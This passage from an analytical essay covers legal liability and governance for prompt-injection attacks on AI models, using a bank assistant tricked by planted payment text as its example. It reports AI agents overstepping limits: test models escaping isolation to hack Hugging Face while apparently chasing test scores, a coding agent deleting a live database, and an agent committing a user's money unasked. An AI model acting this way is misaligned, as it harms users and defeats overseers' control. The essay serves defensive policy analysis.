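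Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers haven't found it independently and somebody is working on a repair. In Cline's case, publication got the agent removed within an hour, after five weeks of private messages had achieved nothing. Publication also reaches people the researcher couldn't contact individually, such as other deployers with the same design and customers deciding whether to connect an assistant to their email. However, those who find flaws have their own interests. Adversa AI recommends its own product as a defence against the attack described in its post, and a firm in that position benefits from publishing early and sounding alarmed.

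Researchers often turn to the Menlo Report, a guide to ethical research on computer systems that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts three principles from medical research (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

Respect for persons is a reason to test on consenting volunteers or one's own accounts, as Embrace The Red did, and to tell people about risks they would want to know of. Dragos couldn't ask the providers for consent without spoiling its experiment, but it used decoys, so it put no customer's secrets at risk. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh likely benefits against likely harms and to reduce the harms where they can. Justice requires them to consider who bears the risk of publication, which may fall on people with no security team to read the report. Respect for law and public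 interest includes being open about methods and accountable for the results.

These principles rule out some conduct, such as testing an attack on strangers' inboxes, but they don't determine when a researcher should publish. Respect for persons and beneficence can conflict, since users may have a claim to know about a flaw even when telling everyone would help some attackers. The researcher can ease this conflict by publishing what an attack does, which products it affects and how to limit the damage, while withholding the text that carries it out. Adversa AI did roughly this, although its post explains the technique in enough detail that a skilled attacker might rebuild the attack.

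A fixed date for disclosure, agreed at the start, is fairer than waiting for a full fix. The researcher should bring the date forward if criminals are already using the attack, and has reason to postpone it if the company is making real progress, as Microsoft was. The company can use the time to remove the permissions that make the attack harmful. If it has done nothing by the agreed date, further delay mostly protects the company.

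## Courts, regulators and contracts: who has to pay

A customer who loses money because a company ignored a reported flaw might sue, but no court appears to have decided yet who must pay when a stranger's planted text misdirects an AI assistant. In 2026, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit described even the wider question of who is legally responsible for an AI agent's actions as unsettled in the United States. Lawyers would have to argue from cases in which nobody hijacked the software and from older cases in which criminals broke into ordinary computers.

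### An airline's chatbot and a vendor's hiring software

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

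In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the page the chatbot linked to, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

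After this decision, a bank would struggle to deny responsibility for what its assistant says, or to blame a customer for believing it. But Moffatt won because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A bank could reply that it did take care and that a criminal wrote the false message. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

*Mobley v Workday* concerns a software vendor's liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after the application. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated the traditional task of rejecting applicants to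 it. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and Frankfurt Kurnit's 2026 account reports no verdict.

The Workday case suggests that a vendor can't always avoid liability by blaming the business that bought its software. However, the American laws on job discrimination expressly cover an employer's agents, and a claim for stolen savings would have no such provision to rely on. An integrator that runs a bank's whole customer service is in a position like Workday's, but a provider that only supplies the underlying model hasn't taken over any of the bank's decisions, so it is harder to treat as the bank's agent.

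### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to City & State PA (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No outsider had hijacked the models, and METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

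Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public-interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. The group argues that OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law by disabling the agents' safeguards and setting them tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that people at OpenAI caused the Hugging Face break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, and it wants a court order against such practices.

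California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of deceiving the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but gave investigators little information that wasn't already public. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). No court has yet tested any of these allegations at trial.

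If a court agrees with Bonta about foreseeability, the ruling would help victims of hijacked assistants argue that a company can foresee a kind of harm without predicting each step the software takes. A bank would then gain little by saying that it couldn't have predicted a particular thief's wording.

The ruling would leave open how to divide responsibility between a provider, an integrator and a deployer, because OpenAI built the models, ran them and chose their safeguards. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties.

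The Hugging Face case also does not involve a criminal whose choice came between the company and the harm. American courts often hold a careless defendant liable despite a third party's crime, if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A victim of prompt injection would still have to show that the risk of such an attack made the defendant's conduct careless in the particular application.

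Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bank could still blame the thief, because the statute lets defendants dispute causation and argue that others share the fault.

### What regulators say about "rogue" AI

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to talking about AI agents as if they were people. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he argued that if a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, also reports his claim that when companies said a system had escaped human control, the records later showed it following instructions. Brinsa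 notes that these remarks aren't law.

They also don't fit prompt injection well. The bank's assistant did follow instructions, but they came from the thief. On Ferguson's view, the software can't be blamed, but that doesn't determine how much of the blame belongs to the bank.

It is useful to ask who gave the software its access. Brinsa describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, but in an unrelated file the agent found a credential that let it delete the data without anyone's confirmation. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who hijacked such an agent would have had the same access.

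Ferguson's earlier position might help the bank. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He argued that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. But Rytr supplied a tool that its users might use to deceive other people, whereas the bank exposes its own customers, who have trusted it to keep their money safe, to a thief.

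An older FTC case, against the hotel company Wyndham, is closer to prompt injection. Hackers broke into Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment details of more than 600,000 guests. Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when it is the victim of a crime. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected this, reasoning that a company may be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly. The FTC could make a similar argument against a deployer that gave an assistant broad access and ignored warnings. The settlement only required Wyndham to improve its security, and guests got no money from it.

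Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. One difficulty is that the main federal hacking law requires intentional access, and in a hijacking the thief has that intent but the bank probably doesn't. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that such laws extend poorly to autonomous agents.

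### Negligence, defective products and agency law in the bank's case

Suppose again that a customer typed their login details into the thief's message and the thief emptied the account. In the European Union, the customer could start with payments law and might not need to sue over AI. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must refund a payment the customer didn't authorise, minus at most €50, unless the customer was dishonest or grossly negligent. It would be hard to call someone grossly negligent for trusting a message in the bank's own app, so the bank would probably have to pay however careful it had been.

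But this rule doesn't cover every loss. A customer who was tricked into sending the money themselves would have a weaker claim to a refund, and people whose names leaked from the transaction history would need another legal basis for a claim.

**Negligence** is carelessness that the law makes people pay for. The customer would have to show that the bank owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable bank, and so caused a loss that courts compensate. Learned Hand's formula is one way to set that standard. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to consider how a company chose its vendor, tested and monitored the agent, kept people involved and responded to incidents. The firm also thinks conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once better practices become common.

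Proving carelessness may be difficult, since the customer has no access to the bank's records. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says courts needn't always look inside the system. If an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was at fault. The inference is weaker for a hijacked assistant, because attacks sometimes succeed against well-defended assistants too. The customer would have a stronger case with evidence that the bank had left out a known precaution, such as blocking links in the assistant's answers.

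Under strict product liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American courts often judge a product's design by asking whether a safer design was feasible, which raises many of the same questions as asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

A safer design was clearly feasible for the bank's application. No provider could have supplied a model immune to planted text, but a customer might point to a competitor's model that resisted attacks far better. Even so, product liability in the United States mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so a claim for stolen savings alone would probably fail.

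**Agency law** deals with people who act for others, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. The person or company they act for is the principal. A principal is bound by acts it authorised, and also by acts that outsiders reasonably believed it had authorised because of its own conduct. Lawyers call the authority in the second case "apparent authority". A principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may also become responsible for it.

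The doctrine of apparent authority suits the case against the bank well. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a clerk at a firm of English solicitors tricked a widow into signing over her property to him. The firm didn't know about the fraud or gain from it, but the House of Lords held it liable because it had put the clerk in a position to deal with its clients. The bank likewise put the assistant in its app and invited customers to rely on it. A legal agent must agree to act for someone, which software can't do, so the customer would be asking the court to extend the doctrine. The extension would be modest, since the bank's conduct gave customers the same reason for trust.

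The opposite problem arises when a user's own agent commits them to something they never wanted. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and Heyneman eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. If a seller plants text that makes someone's agent buy a product, the seller can hardly claim to have believed the user authorised the purchase. A seller who didn't know that someone else had planted the text has a fairer claim to keep the money.

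### The EU's rules on defective products and personal data

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and several of its provisions could have been written with prompt injection in mind:

- A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.
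- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely.
- A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence won't work for prompt injection, because the companies that sell the models have described the flaw themselves. They have a better argument that the flaw isn't a defect in the legal sense. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect an AI model that can't be fooled. I think that argument would be harder to make for an application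 that gives the model far more access than it needs.

The directive would still do little for the bank's customer. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. People could claim under it if a hijacked health assistant led them to take the wrong dose of a drug, or if their agent deleted their family photographs. But the harms people more often fear from prompt injection are emptied accounts and leaked conversations, and victims of those would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

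The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of the gap. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must protect it with security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. These duties cover everyone whose data the organisation holds, including people who aren't its customers, such as a landlord or therapist named in a customer's transaction history.

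In 2019 hackers took the data of more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and some of those people sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate. But the organisation holding the data has to prove that its security was appropriate, and it can't avoid paying compensation merely because a third party did the hacking. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage.

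This is probably the best guide to how a European court would treat a leak caused by prompt injection. A bank could defend itself even though an attack got through if it had limited what the assistant could read, tested it against adaptive attacks and kept logs. Its case would be much weaker if it could show only a filter's advertised detection rate. However, individual awards for worry alone may be too small to be worth suing for unless many people bring a claim together.

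### Proposals for changing the rules

Legal scholars disagree about how much of this law needs to change. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that most AI systems resemble traditional products and that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs only targeted refinements. For example, courts already handle uncertain causes in medical cases where nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved a patient.

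Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would make it easier to sue over a badly trained model, but it fits prompt injection less well. A manufacturing defect usually affects a single item, such as a bottle with a cracked neck, whereas no current model can reliably separate instructions from data, so every copy has the same flaw.

Herbosch's distinction between victims is more helpful. A driver chooses to use an autonomous car, but a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved in their care. Developers and deployers have a stronger case for sharing a loss with someone who knowingly relied on the system than with someone who had no say. An employee who connects a risky agent to their own inbox might fairly bear part of the loss, but the colleagues whose emails the agent leaks shouldn't.

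*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from agency law. An employer normally keeps an agent loyal by rewarding good work, monitoring what they do and enforcing the contract if they cheat. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale nobody can follow. Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because an assistant may serve its user well until it reads text planted by a stranger. Suing the assistant would achieve nothing, so any threat of legal action has to target the companies that can restrict it.

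Yao proposes a more concrete test, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which courts would look for four features in an agent's design. It would:

1. describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation first;
2. show its sources and how uncertain its advice is;
3. check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal;
4. keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

A judge could check for these features without being an expert in machine learning. If a company's logs were missing, the court could draw conclusions against it.

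Yao divides responsibility by comparing the agent with human workers. Someone who hires an independent contractor sets the goal but not the method, and usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. Heyneman similarly asked for a speaking slot without choosing how the agent got it, so Yao would place responsibility first on whoever let the agent commit money without a limit. When an agent abandons its user's goal altogether, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a private errand for which the employer isn't liable. The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable.

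None of Yao's four example cases involves an outside attacker. The phishing message in the bank's app would count as a frolic, since a question about recent payments has no connection to a demand for login details. The customer should indeed owe nothing. But an attacker diverted the assistant from the customer's goal, and holding only its developer liable would free the bank from liability even though it chose to give the assistant text written by strangers.

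The confirmation requirement also worries me, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. Yao would let a user's informed decision to relax the controls count against that user, but a court should be slow to treat a tired user's click as an informed decision. Yao also accepts spending caps and sandboxes as safeguards, and these avoid the problem.

### Whether strict liability would deter useful systems

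Strict liability, which holds companies liable without fault, would spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but it might discourage companies from offering useful products. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Some AI systems bring large benefits to people other than the company running them, a related problem that Herbosch counts among the few that set AI apart.

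The invented bank from the earlier discussion of risk shows how this could happen. It spends £15,000 a year on a precaution, and its assistant still causes an expected loss of £20,000. Suppose the assistant is worth £50,000 a year more than the best alternative, with half going to the bank and half to customers in saved time. The benefits exceed the total cost of £35,000, so people are better off overall if the bank launches it. Under a negligence rule, a bank that has taken proper care doesn't pay for the remaining losses, so it gains £10,000 and launches. Under strict liability it would have to pay for those losses too, which would leave it £10,000 worse off, so it wouldn't launch.

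Negligence can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the assistant is worth only £30,000 a year, all of it to the bank. The costs now exceed the benefits, but the bank still launches. It keeps £15,000 after paying for the precaution, while customers bear the £20,000 in losses. In negligence cases, courts usually ask how carefully a company did something, and seldom whether it should have done it at all. Strict liability would stop this launch. The economist Steven Shavell made this general point about the two rules in 1980.

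The deterrence objection is therefore strongest for systems that mostly benefit people other than the deployer, such as a free tool that helps blind users read websites. It is much weaker for a bank's assistant that replaces a call centre, because the bank keeps the savings and can charge for a service that customers value. For ordinary commercial deployments, I find the objection less convincing than the case for making the deployer pay for customers' direct financial losses even when it is not at fault.

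### How contracts and insurance move the cost

A bank that has compensated its customers may try to recover the money from its suppliers, but their contracts will often prevent this. Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to disclaim liability, limit damages, pass compliance duties to deployers and require human oversight. Deployers can ask vendors for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses, but a small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

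OpenAI's terms for American consumers that took effect in December 2024 capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Contracts with businesses often use a year's fees as the cap. Under such a clause, a shop that pays €20 a month for its chatbot could recover at most €240, even if the supplier had clearly broken the contract and the shop owed its customers thousands.

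Providers can accept more risk when it benefits them. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend many of their business customers against copyright claims. They know what they trained their models on, and the promise helps them sell. A provider can argue that hijacking is different because it doesn't know which inboxes and bank records a customer will connect to its model, so it can't price the risk. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic warns that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

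Insurers are also becoming wary. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional services. Not every insurer uses these clauses, and a separate cyber policy may still pay. But a company could deploy an assistant believing it is insured and find out after an attack that it isn't.

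Even if a policy has no AI exclusion, the insurer and the deployer may disagree about whether it covers an attack on an assistant. American courts have disagreed about whether insurance against computer fraud covers a company whose staff sent money to a criminal because of a fake email. In 2016 an appeals court in New Orleans decided that it didn't, because the email was only one part of a wider deception. In 2018 an appeals court in New York decided that it did, in a case where the email system had displayed a false sender. A hijacked assistant resembles both a deceived employee and a compromised computer, so each side could argue for the comparison that favours it. A deployer should agree with its insurer before launch on whether the policy covers such an attack.

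The deployer usually bears most of the loss. That seems fair for a bank, which controls the assistant and has lawyers who can negotiate. It is much less fair to a shop that bought a finished chatbot and can't change its permissions. In that case, the integrator should bear most of the loss, regardless of its standard terms. A provider's liability cap is also hard to defend if the provider gave false assurances about safety, or knew of an easily repaired weakness and didn't fix it.

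Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a contract between two businesses can't limit what consumers or regulators may claim. The therapist whose clients' payments leaked could still sue the bank, and the bank would have to pay even if its supplier's terms and its insurer's exclusions kept it from recovering the money.

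## Responsible-AI frameworks: what they ask of deployers, and what organisations do

A court deciding whether the bank was careless would need a standard to judge it by, and the bank could have used one before it launched the assistant. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published several documents that could help, but nearly all are voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't class an assistant that answers questions about payments as high-risk, so its main security duties wouldn't apply to the bank's.

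### Principles, management standards and lists of attacks

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They call for AI systems to be secure and work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, which covers planted text without naming it. The revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. A separate principle makes everyone involved accountable according to their role. The principles are too general to settle specific design decisions, such as whether a bank should let its model read payment references.

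The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more practical. Version 1.0, released in January 2023, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the bank, mapping would include finding out who can write into the assistant's data, and measuring would include testing how the assistant responds to attacks. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that explicitly describes indirect prompt injection. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

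ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. It requires the organisation to assess how a system could affect individuals and society, and it requires management to approve the remaining risk. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate shows that the company has a process for managing AI, but not that its assistant resists attacks.

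OWASP's lists address the attack most directly. Its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", where a system can do more than it needs to. A separate list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with the hijacking of an agent's goal. These lists are useful to engineers but don't cover who may expose whom to the risk.

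### The European security standard and Singapore's framework for agents

Two longer texts give deployers more specific instructions. One is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. The current version, EN 304 223 V2.1.1, dates from December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It builds on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. The government plans to update the code to match, according to the news service wired-gov.

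The ETSI standard has 13 principles, running from design to disposal. It assigns most of the duties to "developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators", who put one to use. A bank that builds its own assistant is both. The standard uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to conform and "should" for recommendations. Conforming is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard names indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, but it requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which it defines to include any specially crafted input meant to manipulate a model.

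The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals specifically with agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement of the first version in January, presents it as guidance. After more than 60 companies had commented, IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and made small updates on 5 June. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls, and give users what they need to use it responsibly. IMDA warns that planted instructions can make an agent leak or alter data, and that exposure to outside systems makes this more likely.

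### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets the security rule, which mainly concerns providers. A high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article's examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general rule describes it well.

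*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's output can change unexpectedly because of an attack or an innocent change in its data. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs, and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but sets no such level for attacks. With language models, errors and attacks can be hard to tell apart. A buyer who overstates the refund they are due may be lying or may have misread the invoice, and an agent that accepts the claim overpays either way.

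According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the article requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that deployers must suspend use of a system that presents a risk. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them.

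Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

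A system already in use before the duties take effect is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Private companies therefore have some reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes, which is a poor incentive when attacks keep improving.

The Act classifies systems mostly by their purpose, not by what they can access. The bank's assistant would be high-risk if it helped decide who could borrow money. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that a bank using AI to check creditworthiness must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. But an assistant that only answers questions isn't high-risk, even if it reads every payment a customer has made and speaks to them in the bank's name. Prompt injection is dangerous because of what a system can read and do,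 so the high-risk category leaves out many of the systems most exposed to it.

Some duties do apply to ordinary assistants. People generally have to be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the amendments didn't delay this duty, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says it applies from 2 August 2026. But customers who know they are talking to software still don't know that a stranger may have written part of the answer. The amendments also weakened the rule on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

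Banks in the EU face a stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 but wasn't written with language models in mind. It requires banks to test their computer systems, manage the risks from suppliers and report major incidents to their supervisor. They must also tell customers about any major incident that affects the customers' financial interests, and the bank's management bears the final responsibility. Apart from data protection law, this is probably the most important binding security law for a bank's assistant, and a shop with a chatbot faces no equivalent.

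The table compares the duties of deployers in these texts. "Yes" means the text contains or recommends the duty, whether or not anyone can enforce it.

| Duty | OECD | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | ETSI | IMDA | AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding?** | No | No | No, but auditors can certify it | No | No | **Yes**, from December 2027 |
| Assess before deployment | In general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly the provider's duty |
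| Limit permissions | No | In general terms | In general terms | Yes | Yes | Not listed for deployers |
| Oversee | Yes | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log | In general terms | In general terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for at least six months |
| Inform users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including about unsolved threats | Yes | Workers, and people subject to AI-assisted decisions |
| Report incidents | No | Yes | Yes | Requires an incident plan | Internally | Yes, to the provider and authorities |
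| Withdraw | Yes | Yes | In general terms | Requires a recovery plan | Yes | Yes, suspend use |

Limiting permissions is the precaution with the best experimental support, yet Article 26 doesn't list it among deployers' duties. Article 15 may require a provider to build in such limits, but the deployer often decides which accounts and records to connect.

### The bank's assistant under the European standard

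Neither of the two detailed texts existed when bunq launched its assistant in 2023, so what follows isn't a judgement on bunq. Suppose a bank today wanted to launch a similar assistant that answers questions about spending, and to conform to the ETSI standard. Before launch, it would have to take these steps:

1. Document what the assistant is for, what the security risks are and how the bank will reduce them. The bank would record, for instance, that customers want to ask about their grocery bills and that this may require payment references.
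2. Analyse the threats. The standard gives three examples, which are poisoned training data and two ways of extracting information about that data from a model.
3. Give the assistant only the permissions it needs to function, and assess the risk of each. Transaction fields that no customer asks about would have to go.
4. Check and clean the data that reaches the model.
5. Test the assistant, preferably with independent specialists.
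6. Tell customers about any threat that the developer can't resolve.
7. Set up logs, publish a way for outsiders to report flaws, and try out a plan for handling incidents.

A careful bank would probably find the danger in payment references at the second or third step. A bank that analysed only the three example threats could miss it, because none of them involves a stranger writing to the assistant. The third step also depends on how the bank describes the assistant's function. If the bank decides that customers should be able to ask about anything in their records, the assistant will count as needing every field.

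The sixth step is the most demanding. No developer can fully resolve prompt injection at present, so a bank that wanted to conform would have to tell all its customers about it. The standard recommends describing the risk, the possible effects and what customers should do. Banks may not like this, but they could keep the message short and useful, for example by saying that the assistant will never ask for login details and that anyone who sees such a request should close the chat and phone the bank. Since most people in experiments missed an opening notice, the bank should also ensure that the assistant cannot show a link or a login form.

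David C, whose advice follows an earlier version of the standard, suggests checking the logs for failed attempts by the assistant to use its tools. Attackers usually need several tries to get their wording right, so a run of failures may give the bank an early warning.

The standard requires that developers and operators "shall ensure" their systems withstand adversarial attacks. Taken literally, this is impossible for an assistant that reads strangers' text. But the standard also acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk whatever controls are in place. The two passages are consistent if "withstand" means that an attack does little damage. On a stricter reading, an auditor would have to fail every such assistant, however well designed.

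The standard offers very little to the landlord and the therapist in the customer's transaction history. They are "affected entities", which it oddly defines as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. Developers and operators should support them during and after an incident, but the duty to explain unresolved threats covers only users, so the bank needn't tell the therapist anything before launch.

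### The same assistant under Singapore's framework

IMDA starts with a list of factors that make an agent more or less risky. The bank's assistant is riskier because it handles sensitive data in a field where few errors are acceptable, and because it runs on models that another company controls. It may only be able to read records, which usually lowers a system's risk score, but a lower score would be misleading here because Blue41's attack didn't need the assistant to change anything.

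IMDA contrasts an agent that reads only an internal knowledge base, maintained by trusted staff, with one that reads the open web. Anyone who makes a two-cent payment can write text in the bank's transaction records. The bank could misjudge this factor and treat the records as the safer kind of source, because they sit in its own database and its own staff maintain them.

The framework also recommends "taint tracing", which would correct this mistake. A team maps every route by which untrusted data can travel through a system. Here the route starts when a sender types a reference into a payment form. The text then goes into the customer's record, into the model's input and, in whatever form the model gives it, onto the customer's screen. Anyone who drew this route would see that a stranger's words could appear to be the bank's own. Taint tracing needs only a whiteboard and people who know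 the system, and it is the step in either text most likely to have caught the flaw that Blue41 found.

The bank would next set limits, for which IMDA prefers fixed rules to instructions in the model's prompt. Software that strips every link from the assistant's answers is more reliable than telling the model not to include any. The bank would also decide which managers set the limits, who builds and tests the assistant, and what its suppliers must disclose. If a supplier's system is too opaque, the bank should consider another one or give the assistant less data.

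The framework also recommends human approval for serious or hard-to-reverse actions, such as payments, but that wouldn't stop a false message.

Before launch, the bank would test the whole sequence of steps repeatedly, in conditions close to real use. IMDA describes how Google and several Singaporean government bodies did this with agents that operate a computer. One agent had to test other companies' chatbots, so the testers considered what would happen if a chatbot's replies contained harmful instructions. In some cases the agent visited web addresses given in those instructions. A list of permitted sites would reduce this risk.

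The bank would then release the assistant gradually, perhaps to its own staff first. That limits how many people a flaw can hurt. Everyday use will also reveal ordinary mistakes, but it may not reveal flaws that only an attacker would exploit, because a pilot with 200 employees isn't a very attractive target.

Finally, the bank would tell customers that they are talking to an AI agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if it goes wrong. It would also explain customers' own responsibilities, and the framework's example is double-checking everything the agent tells them. This is the weakest advice in the framework, since few people will check every answer, and a bank could use the instruction to blame customers for the agent's mistakes.

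A bank that properly followed either text would probably not have launched with the flaw that Blue41 found. But neither text sets an attack success rate above which the bank may not launch, or requires the bank to compensate anyone.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

Once precautions are in place, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. IMDA leaves this decision to the organisation that deploys the agent. Under the ETSI standard, operators are to choose controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", taking cost into account. NIST doesn't prescribe a level of acceptable risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives the decision to the organisation's management.

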